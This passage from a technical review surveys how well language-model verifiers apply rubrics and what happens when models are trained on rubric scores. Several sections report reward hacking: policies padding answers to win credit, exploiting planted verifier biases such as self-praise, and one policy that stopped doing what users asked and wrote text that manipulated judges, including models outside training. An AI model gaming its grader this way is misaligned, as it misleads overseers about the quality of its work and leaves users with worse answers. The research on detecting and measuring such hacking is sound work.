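Verifiers agree with people more closely when the criteria are concrete. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, introduce RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 cases, each pairing a model's output with one criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808). The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

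The table gives the balanced accuracy of eight of the 18 models tested. All eight are older than the leading models of late 2026.

| Verifier | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
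| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People, against the final labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best verifiers come close to human accuracy. A small model such as Qwen3.5-9B, which needs little enough compute to run throughout training, does nearly as well on reports but much worse on coding records, where the evidence is scattered across many steps.

Peng and colleagues read the stronger models' mistakes and found two main kinds. Verifiers sometimes accept partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and sometimes add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. In one case, the criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but quoted the hidden rule against revealing it, and the verifier passed the answer because of the refusal.

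Each model has its own pattern of errors. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but permissive on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly the reverse. Telling the verifier to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt tuned for one verifier may make another less accurate.

These results probably overstate how well a verifier would perform on R. RuVerBench excludes criteria that called for subjective preference or that nobody could check from the available evidence. G often concerns checkable facts, but S and A require more judgement, because the verifier has to decide whether a detail is relevant or a passage is misleading. RuVerBench also uses yes-or-no labels, whereas the terms of R can take values in between.

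Accuracy is much lower on difficult criteria. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected a hard set of criteria on which several verifiers disagreed. Balanced accuracy on this set ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely better than guessing, to 84.8% for OpenAI's o3. But o3 was one of two models that supplied the set's final labels, which may have helped it come first. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample from the whole benchmark.

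In the same study, four verifiers averaged about 81% accuracy on criteria that forbid content and 79% on criteria that require it. This gives some reassurance about A, since checking for absence was no harder than checking for presence, at least when the criterion named what to look for.

### Several criteria in one call

A verifier can also change its verdict on a criterion when it checks others at the same time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) calls this multi-rule inconsistency. In one of its examples, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply says that it generally is, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violations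 when it checked the rule together with 56 others.

When verifiers were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient about a rule when it was part of a larger set. The inconsistency increased with the size of the set for every model tested. Prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training of the verifier did.

Inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong, since a verifier could be too strict when it checks a rule on its own. Studies with reference labels suggest that separate checks are usually more accurate. Pan and colleagues compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole checklist, asking for reasoning in both cases. Separate calls raised balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. In Peng and colleagues' tests, combining criteria made little consistent difference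 on research reports, but on coding records every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

The effect could matter for R even though it has only three criteria, because G and S each need a verdict on every claim. For an answer with five claims, a single call would have to settle 11 questions: five about support, five about specificity and one about adversarial content. Leniency would matter most for A, where missing one violation can raise R by a third of the scale. Using a separate call for each term is safer, but scoring 16 answers to a prompt would then take at least 48 calls instead of 16.

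### When rubrics help judges choose

A rubric's total scores can still rank answers well when many of its verdicts on individual criteria are wrong. Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with a machine-translated rubric and with one that physicians had adapted for Japan. The verdicts differed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, but roughly nine in ten pairs of models came out in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.817). Wrong verdicts matter more in training, because it uses the scores of single answers rather than a model's average over 79 conversations.

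*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested whether rubrics help judges choose between two answers to a HealthBench question. The good answer came from a physician, and a Qwen model wrote the bad one by following rubrics for unrelated questions. The judges, also Qwen models, were compared under four conditions: no rubric, five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 narrower criteria shared across questions, and the physicians' criteria for that question.

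The question-specific criteria were consistently the most accurate, and the 37 shared criteria were also more accurate than no rubric. Broader criteria produced many ties because judges marked both answers as meeting them. R is most like the five broad criteria, although its graded terms should produce fewer ties.

However, the way Dhole made the bad answers favours specific rubrics, because an answer written to meet criteria for another question will fail the criteria for this one. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well specific rubrics work for choosing between two sensible answers to the same question, which is what training usually requires.

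### When rubrics mislead judges

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on two sets of paired answers. The first was 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which contains hard questions on which one answer is objectively better. The second was PPE, which contains about 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

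| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench accuracy | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by the researchers' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

A rubric written from the question alone lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by almost 13 points, to below chance. Ties may explain part of this result if the researchers counted them as errors. Writing the rubric with sample answers in view eliminated the drop on JudgeBench, but agreement with human judgements was still slightly lower than with no rubric.

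The refined rubrics were better on both sets. The method splits any criterion that more than two sample answers meet, because it does little to separate good answers from bad ones. It also discards criteria on which a weak model's answers score higher than a strong model's, removes near-duplicates and gives less weight to criteria that tend to produce the same result. A rubric typically grew from about seven criteria to 20.

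Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that most rubrics a model writes for itself barely change its choices. To see what good and bad ones do, they had GPT-5 grade the rubrics and took 300 pairs of answers for which they had at least one of each:

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

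This comparison is partly circular because GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A "high quality" rubric is therefore partly defined as one that points to the right answer. The figures still show that judges follow a misleading rubric even on pairs they might otherwise get right. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained a verifier to assess each rubric first and ignore it if it seems misleading. Combined with a better rubric writer, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3.

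*RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that giving the judges more computation at run time did not close the gap.

### Invented, reversed and repeated criteria

Dhole also compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics. When a model wrote a rubric from the question alone, 55.7% of its criteria had no close counterpart in the physicians' rubric, and 56.4% of the physicians' criteria had no close counterpart in the model's. Showing rubrics for similar questions to the model reduced both figures to about 41%. Dhole calls the model's unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the physicians omitted.

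One printed example also has a more basic fault, because the generated rubric deducts points for things a good answer should do. The question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The rubric awards 17 points for good advice, such as listing the signs that require emergency transfer, but deducts 17 points for criteria such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". Read literally, it gives a perfect answer a score of 0. The same reversal can affect A, but here the rubric writer made the error rather than the verifier. This may help explain why rubrics generated this way gave physicians' answers an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

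Showing the model similar rubrics made its criteria more specific but also more repetitive. A rubric might award points for recommending a transfer and then deduct points for failing to recommend one. Physicians repeat criteria too. Their rubric for the same question has two criteria worth 10 points each for arranging transport, and deducts 10 points for failing to advise the woman to prepare for transfer. An answer that never mentions transfer therefore loses 30 points, or 40% of the 75 available, for one omission. That weight may be right for the most important piece of advice, but whoever writes the rubric should choose it deliberately, rather than create it by accident by writing the same requirement three times.

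R can also count one error several times. If one of five claims contains an invented figure and only G is affected, R falls by 0.07. If S counts only supported claims and A includes a penalty for seriously misleading figures, the same error can lower R by up to 0.47. Some overlap is useful because it discourages guessing, but it can also cause an answer with one wrong number to score lower than an answer with very little information.

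### Expert writing compared with AI writing

Rubrics can also favour machine-written text over the work of experts. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta study dated October 30, 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues removed a section from each of a set of selected computer science papers and had models write a replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared the replacements with the originals. With no rubric, they preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which model judged it. With an ordinary generated rubric, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

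The generated rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain, so they rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for deliberately leaving things out. A verifier could apply such a checklist correctly and still rank the sections badly.

The researchers assumed the originals were better and did not ask readers to confirm it. *LitReview Arena* (2026) gives more direct evidence from literature reviews. Experts ranked human drafts first, but a Qwen judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. The judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers.

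To remedy this, Meta's researchers rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics until human writing scored higher. They used 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for checking. On the held-out papers, the average score for human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the score for model sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection more than coverage. The results still depended on the verifier. With rubrics improved in the same way for stories and Wikipedia articles, Qwen3.5-27B still scored the machine's writing higher, while the stronger verifiers scored the human's higher.

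There is little human evidence for this remedy. The researchers trained a model on the new rubrics and compared its sections with the untrained model's in a blind test on their own papers. They preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 99%. Both sections were always machine-written, so the test doesn't show whether the rubrics rank human and machine writing as experts would.

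Agreement also falls as the question becomes less concrete. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared rubric verdicts with scientists' opinions of AI-written research. The two agreed on all 41 judgements of whether a paper had followed the requested direction, on about 80% of the major weaknesses that experts identified, and on about 69% of points about scientific quality and impact. One expert objected that a paper didn't tell a story, which is hard to turn into a criterion. Agreement can also be low on concrete tasks such as checking citations. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025), specialised judges matched experts on the faithfulness of citations only 53% of the time, compared with 78% and 66% for the paper's own two evaluators.

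### Uncertainty and recalibration

Agreement between different verifiers is a useful sign that a verdict is reliable. When all four of Pan and colleagues' main verifiers agreed, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, below the best single verifier's 79.9%. A developer could accept unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

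Asking the same verifier repeatedly helps less than combining different models. Hisada and colleagues found that regrading alone changed 7.3% of verdicts. Voting can average out this noise, and Peng and colleagues got most of the benefit from three to five votes. But more votes can't correct a mistake the verifier makes every time. Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average, so combining different models should catch mistakes that repetition misses.

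Consistent errors need recalibration, or adjusting a verifier's scores to match human ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when the judges made errors on essay traits such as grammar and vocabulary, they scored below the human label 96.9% to 99.5% of the time. Adding one level would fix a judge that always scored one level too low. But compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma-4-31B was too lenient on some HealthBench criteria and too strict on others, so adding a single constant can't align the two verifiers. G, S and A would each need a separate adjustment.

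If a sample of human labels gives a verifier's false-positive rate f and false-negative rate m, a developer can correct the share of criteria that it marks as met:

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.20 and m = 0.05, an observed share of 0.65 is corrected to 0.60, and an observed share of 0.35 to 0.20. The verifier's errors had inflated the weaker set's share more, shrinking a true gap of 0.40 to 0.30. The formula corrects averages over many verdicts but can't be used to find which verdicts were wrong.

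The correction may also fail to transfer between queries, because error rates depend on the material. A verifier that reads a short trial report accurately may miss evidence in a long one, so the same G can mean different things for two questions. Scores from question-specific rubrics are even harder to compare, since each rubric has its own scale. In Dhole's tests, the same physician-written answers averaged between −0.035 and 0.408 depending on how a model had generated the rubrics.

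With labelled examples from each kind of query, the scores could be corrected separately for each kind. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, which removes any error that raises or lowers all their scores equally. It doesn't remove a bias toward one kind of answer, such as the generated rubrics' bias toward sections that repeat the whole paper.

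## What happens when a model is trained on the score

A verifier whose scores match human judgments on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training, because the answers it has to judge keep changing as the policy learns. Training on rubric scores has improved models on some outside tests, but it has also produced policies whose scores rose while their answers got worse.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

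In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the verifier used the whole rubric to give a single rating from 1 to 10. A policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a rating with no rubric, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%.

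The rating with no rubric is a weak baseline. A model wrote the rubrics from reference answers that the plain rater never saw, so the rubric verifier had more information to work with. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, helps to separate the two effects:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
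| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Access to the reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. The benefit of rubrics also depended on the verifier. In a separate comparison, they raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter verifier but by only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

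GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the main experiments and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. GPQA largely avoids this problem because each question has a known answer, but the gain on GPQA is much smaller.

Bhattarai and colleagues used a model to write questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The verifier also received the source passage as evidence, which makes this design closer to G.

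| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, scored by rubric | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The rubric score rose by 45.6 points, while scores on the four outside tests rose by an average of 5.1. On GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options, the untrained model did no better than guessing. After training, it answered 16 more of the 198 questions correctly. This gain is encouraging, but it comes from one training run and one answer per question.

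It is also unclear how much of the outside gain came from the rubrics. Ordinary supervised training on questions and answers from the same documents raised the rubric score to 41.8%, but Bhattarai and colleagues didn't report how the resulting model did on the outside tests. Practice with scientific questions might have helped under either kind of training. GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the rewards and graded the new questions, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have learned to exploit it.

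### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for that kind of exploitation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 scientific ones, with either a weak or a strong verifier. They did one run for each of the four combinations and kept all other settings identical. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

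The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the training verifier credited in the new copy's answers but not in the previous copy's. They then calculated

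exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier credits ten new criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that only some of the panel rejects doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is fairly conservative.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
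| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, and their exploitation rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger policies got higher scores from the panel but didn't exploit the verifier any less.

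The 65% rate covers only credits that were new since the last copy, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the policy's total score was false. The rate could also rise without any new exploitation, because as the policy runs out of real improvements, a growing share of the new credits will be random verifier errors. But random errors alone wouldn't explain why the training score kept climbing after the panel's score had stopped.

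HealthBench provided a partly independent check, since GPT-4.1 graded the answers and the rubrics weren't used in training. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Even with the weak verifier, the policy ended with a higher score than it started with, and the later decline came from training for too long.

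On answers from older GPT-4 models, the panel members' macro F1 against human experts' labels was between 0.79 and 0.81. The strong verifier scored 0.80, so when it disagreed with the panel, the panel wasn't necessarily right. Some of the exploitation measured under the strong verifier is therefore probably panel error. The weak verifier scored only slightly lower, 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, but training with it gave very different results.

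### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain, in one sentence per case, why the verifiers wrongly gave credit in 53,447 cases. They grouped the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples below illustrate them with the blood-pressure trial.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | States the fall in blood pressure and compares it with placebo | The fall, but no comparison |
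| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Warns that the trial did not include patients over 75 | "The patients were aged 40 to 75" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that 61 patients dropped out before week 12 | A general remark about dropouts |

In almost a third of all cases, the criterion had two parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only one. In another fifth, it accepted an answer that only touched on the right topic. Stronger verifiers also accepted partial evidence in Peng and colleagues' tests.

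The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more and more answers that nearly met a criterion, and the verifiers tended to count them as meeting it. The policy doesn't seem to have discovered any exotic tricks.

R avoids some errors of the first kind if the verifier splits the answer into single claims before checking them, but the other two kinds can still affect it. For example, S rises if the verifier infers a detail the answer never gave.

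### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A stronger verifier awards less credit wrongly, but it can't make up for criteria the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the final policy from the medical run that had the stronger verifier. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

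On 432 prompts, both comparisons produced a winner by majority vote. On 304 of these, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. The average ratings from the rubric-free judges, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
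| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy had learned to include more. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which an answer meets by including something, and absence-based ones, which it meets by avoiding something. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

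The largest rise was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. Answers met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards, but the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy slightly lower on safety.

Rubrics may have this imbalance because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. Adding a few negative criteria might not help. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies using rubrics with and without pitfall criteria, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suspect that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

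The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence-based criteria had no such link with length. But the researchers didn't retrain the policy with different weights to see whether the problem went away, and the rule that adds up the criteria could instead be the cause.

The policy may not have become less accurate per claim, even though its correctness rating fell. Meeting more presence-based criteria was associated with more false claims, which is still bad for a patient, but not with a larger share of false claims. The judges' instructions tied the correctness rating to the number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more, so an answer that doubles in length at the same error rate will lose marks.

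Even the rubric-free judges had a prompt that listed the five qualities in the table and told them to put a short, fully accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. A prompt that stressed thoroughness might have narrowed the gap or even reversed it. No human readers compared the answers, which would have been the most direct test.

In the same comparison on HealthBench, overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and conciseness by 1.38 instead of 2.91. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, which fits the explanation, although the prompts also differ.

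A stronger verifier also helped but did not solve the problem. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in the best of these four runs, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once, so another run could have given somewhat different figures.

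R doesn't reward extra claims, so a policy trained on it would probably shorten its answers instead of padding them, as happened with a strict reward made only of factuality terms. The policy would still sacrifice any quality the rubric doesn't reward, such as completeness or clarity.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

The weak verifier's damage came late in training, so a developer could avoid much of it by stopping in time. The training score can't be used to decide when to stop, because in the weak runs it was still rising at the end. Rescoring every saved copy of the model with three leading models works but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no verifier.

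The method puts the rubric in the policy's prompt and has the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions. It then measures how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

Suppose an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, a gap of −0.5. If the figures later in training are −1.0 and −1.2, the gap has narrowed to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it had the rubric.

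In each of the four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak verifiers, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened. The gap was always at its best within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical verifier, stopping at that point gave a panel score at most 0.13% below its peak. Choosing the copy with the highest training score gave a panel score between 0.45% and 1.81% below the peak. Stopping at that point was therefore modestly better, at least by the panel's measure.

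The signal works because the original model could already write good answers when it had the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave its answers 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so the gap was measured against a stable target.

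That target is also the signal's main weakness. The signal measures how closely the policy's answers resemble rubric-following ones, so it can't detect anything the rubric misses. In the strong medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the final copy, which the rubric-free judges rated below the original model. The signal might also be less informative for R, because telling a model to be grounded and specific gives it much less guidance than listing the facts its answer should contain.

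### Planting known biases in the verifier

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which verifier errors a policy could exploit or when it starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the errors themselves. Their system, CHERRL, scores each answer twice. One verifier applies the rubric, and a second looks for a feature unrelated to quality. The training reward is

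reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

They planted four preferences, one at a time: for particular words, polite or reassuring phrases, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They tested each on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the total had diverged from the rubric score and a substantial share of the top-scoring answers contained the planted feature. Because the cut-offs are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

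| Task | Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Polite or reassuring phrases | None found | – |
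| HealthBench | Three-part format | None found | – |

The odds ratio helps explain why the policy found some shortcuts sooner than others. It compares the odds that a feature appears in good answers with the odds that it appears in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 20% of good answers contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 32% of poor answers do (odds of 0.47), the ratio is 0.25 / 0.47 = 0.53.

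Wang and colleagues argue that early training spreads whatever tends to accompany good answers. A closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" is about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so learning the task doesn't suppress it and the bonus soon takes effect. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning the task worked against it at first. On each of the two tasks, a lower ratio went with a later start. This held when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1, though six runs are few to base a rule on. None of the ratios is much above 1, so the evidence mainly shows that features more common in poor answers take longer to exploit. It doesn't show how fast a policy would find a feature that is much more common in good ones.

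Wang and colleagues suggest that hacking didn't emerge in two runs because the feature was too rare in that kind of task. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy happens to write. Longer training might still have uncovered those shortcuts, so these two runs don't show that the verifier was safe.

Once hacking began, the planted feature usually spread quickly, with its frequency rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced this format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95%. A shortcut that is hard for the policy to produce therefore spreads slowly even after the policy has discovered it.

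Self-praise was the shortcut that took longest to appear and did the most harm, and a developer who stopped checking for hacking at step 400 would have missed it. On IFBench, an outside test of instruction following, the policy trained with a preference for self-praise scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% after training without a planted bias and 31.7% before any training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1%, 47.4% and 42.8%. The HealthBench policies that exploited particular words or polite phrases scored 44.4% and 43.2%, slightly above the untrained model.

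Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, then narrows down the step at which the model began using it. Its best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average, and by 82 in the run with the three-part format, where hacking started gradually. A simpler monitor, which judged a sample of steps one by one, detected hacking in only three of the six runs. The test included only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

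CHERRL shows hacking unusually clearly, but in a simplified form. Each run has one large, consistent bias, whereas a real verifier has many smaller, overlapping ones. The policy was always the same 4-billion-parameter model. The rubric score used as the clean measure also comes from a language model, which has its own biases.

### More accurate verifiers that fail in training

Developers usually respond to these problems by looking for a more accurate verifier. That often helps, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but a verifier that is accurate on a fixed test may still make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit during training.

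A more accurate grader can be a worse source of rewards. The clearest example comes from mathematics, where the correct answers are known. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small verifier to recognise correct answers written in unusual ways, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. When they used it to supply rewards, the policy eventually learned to produce worthless answers that the verifier accepted, and real performance collapsed. The same verifier without the extra training was less accurate but led to a better policy, with no sign of hacking.

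The untrained verifier can still be fooled. It accepted many of the tricks that Huang and colleagues had prepared in advance to test it. It probably held up in training only because the policy didn't find those tricks, and a more capable policy might. A third verifier, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, resisted the prepared tricks and also held up in training. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives an answer more chances to mislead the verifier.

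*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made judges more useful, but with a drawback. The researchers treated one strong model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score straight away, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies on the judges' scores and had the strong model grade the results.

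Policies trained on the judges that didn't reason all ended up with high training scores but low scores from the strong model, whatever the judge's size. Giving the largest of these judges a rubric for each prompt made it agree more closely with the strong model, but the policy still exploited the judge. Policies trained on the best reasoning judges did much better, and the strong model's scores for them kept rising.

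When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the most successful policies had stopped doing what users asked and had instead learned to write text that led the judge to give high scores. This text also worked on the strong model and even on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat a much stronger model's answers about 90% of the time. Adding warnings about the trick to the strong model's instructions did not stop it from working.

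This weakens the common safeguard of checking a trained policy with a judge from a different developer. The two judges may share the weakness the policy has learned to exploit, and a panel of three could share it too. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the answers, and the trick appeared consistently in the roughly 100 they read.

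## Combining the criteria into one number

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed criteria missing from the rubric when their policies met more of the rubric but produced worse answers. The way the verdicts are combined may also be at fault. Most of the rewards described so far are weighted sums, so an answer can make up for points lost on one criterion by gaining points on another, which researchers call compensation.

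Suppose a policy writes four answers about the blood-pressure trial. None misleads or addresses the grader, so A = 0 for all four. One is vague, and though all its claims are supported, few are specific. The third makes only specific claims, but half are invented. The last is blank, and the verifier counts it as fully grounded.

| Answer | G | S | Average (R) | Product, G × S × (1 − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
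| Careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.64 |
| Vague | 1 | 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.20 |
| Half invented | 0.5 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

The half-invented answer scores 0.3 lower than the careful one on G but 0.2 higher on S, so its average is only 0.033 lower. The product penalizes it more, giving it 78% of the careful answer's score, compared with 96% under the average. The empty answer's product is zero.

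The difference between the average and the product shrinks in GRPO training, because both rules put the four answers in the same order and GRPO rescales the scores within the group. In the order of the table, the rescaled scores are about +1.15, −0.52, +0.73 and −1.36 with the average, and +1.22, −0.54, +0.66 and −1.34 with the product.

Using a product instead of an average affects training more when it changes the ranking of answers. An answer with G = 0.7 and S = 0.75 averages 0.817, just below the half-invented answer, but its product is 0.525, just above that answer's. For a given total of G and S, the product is highest when the two are equal, so it favours balanced answers. For a patient deciding whether to take the drug, the vague answer should probably rank above the half-invented one, but neither rule ranks it there.

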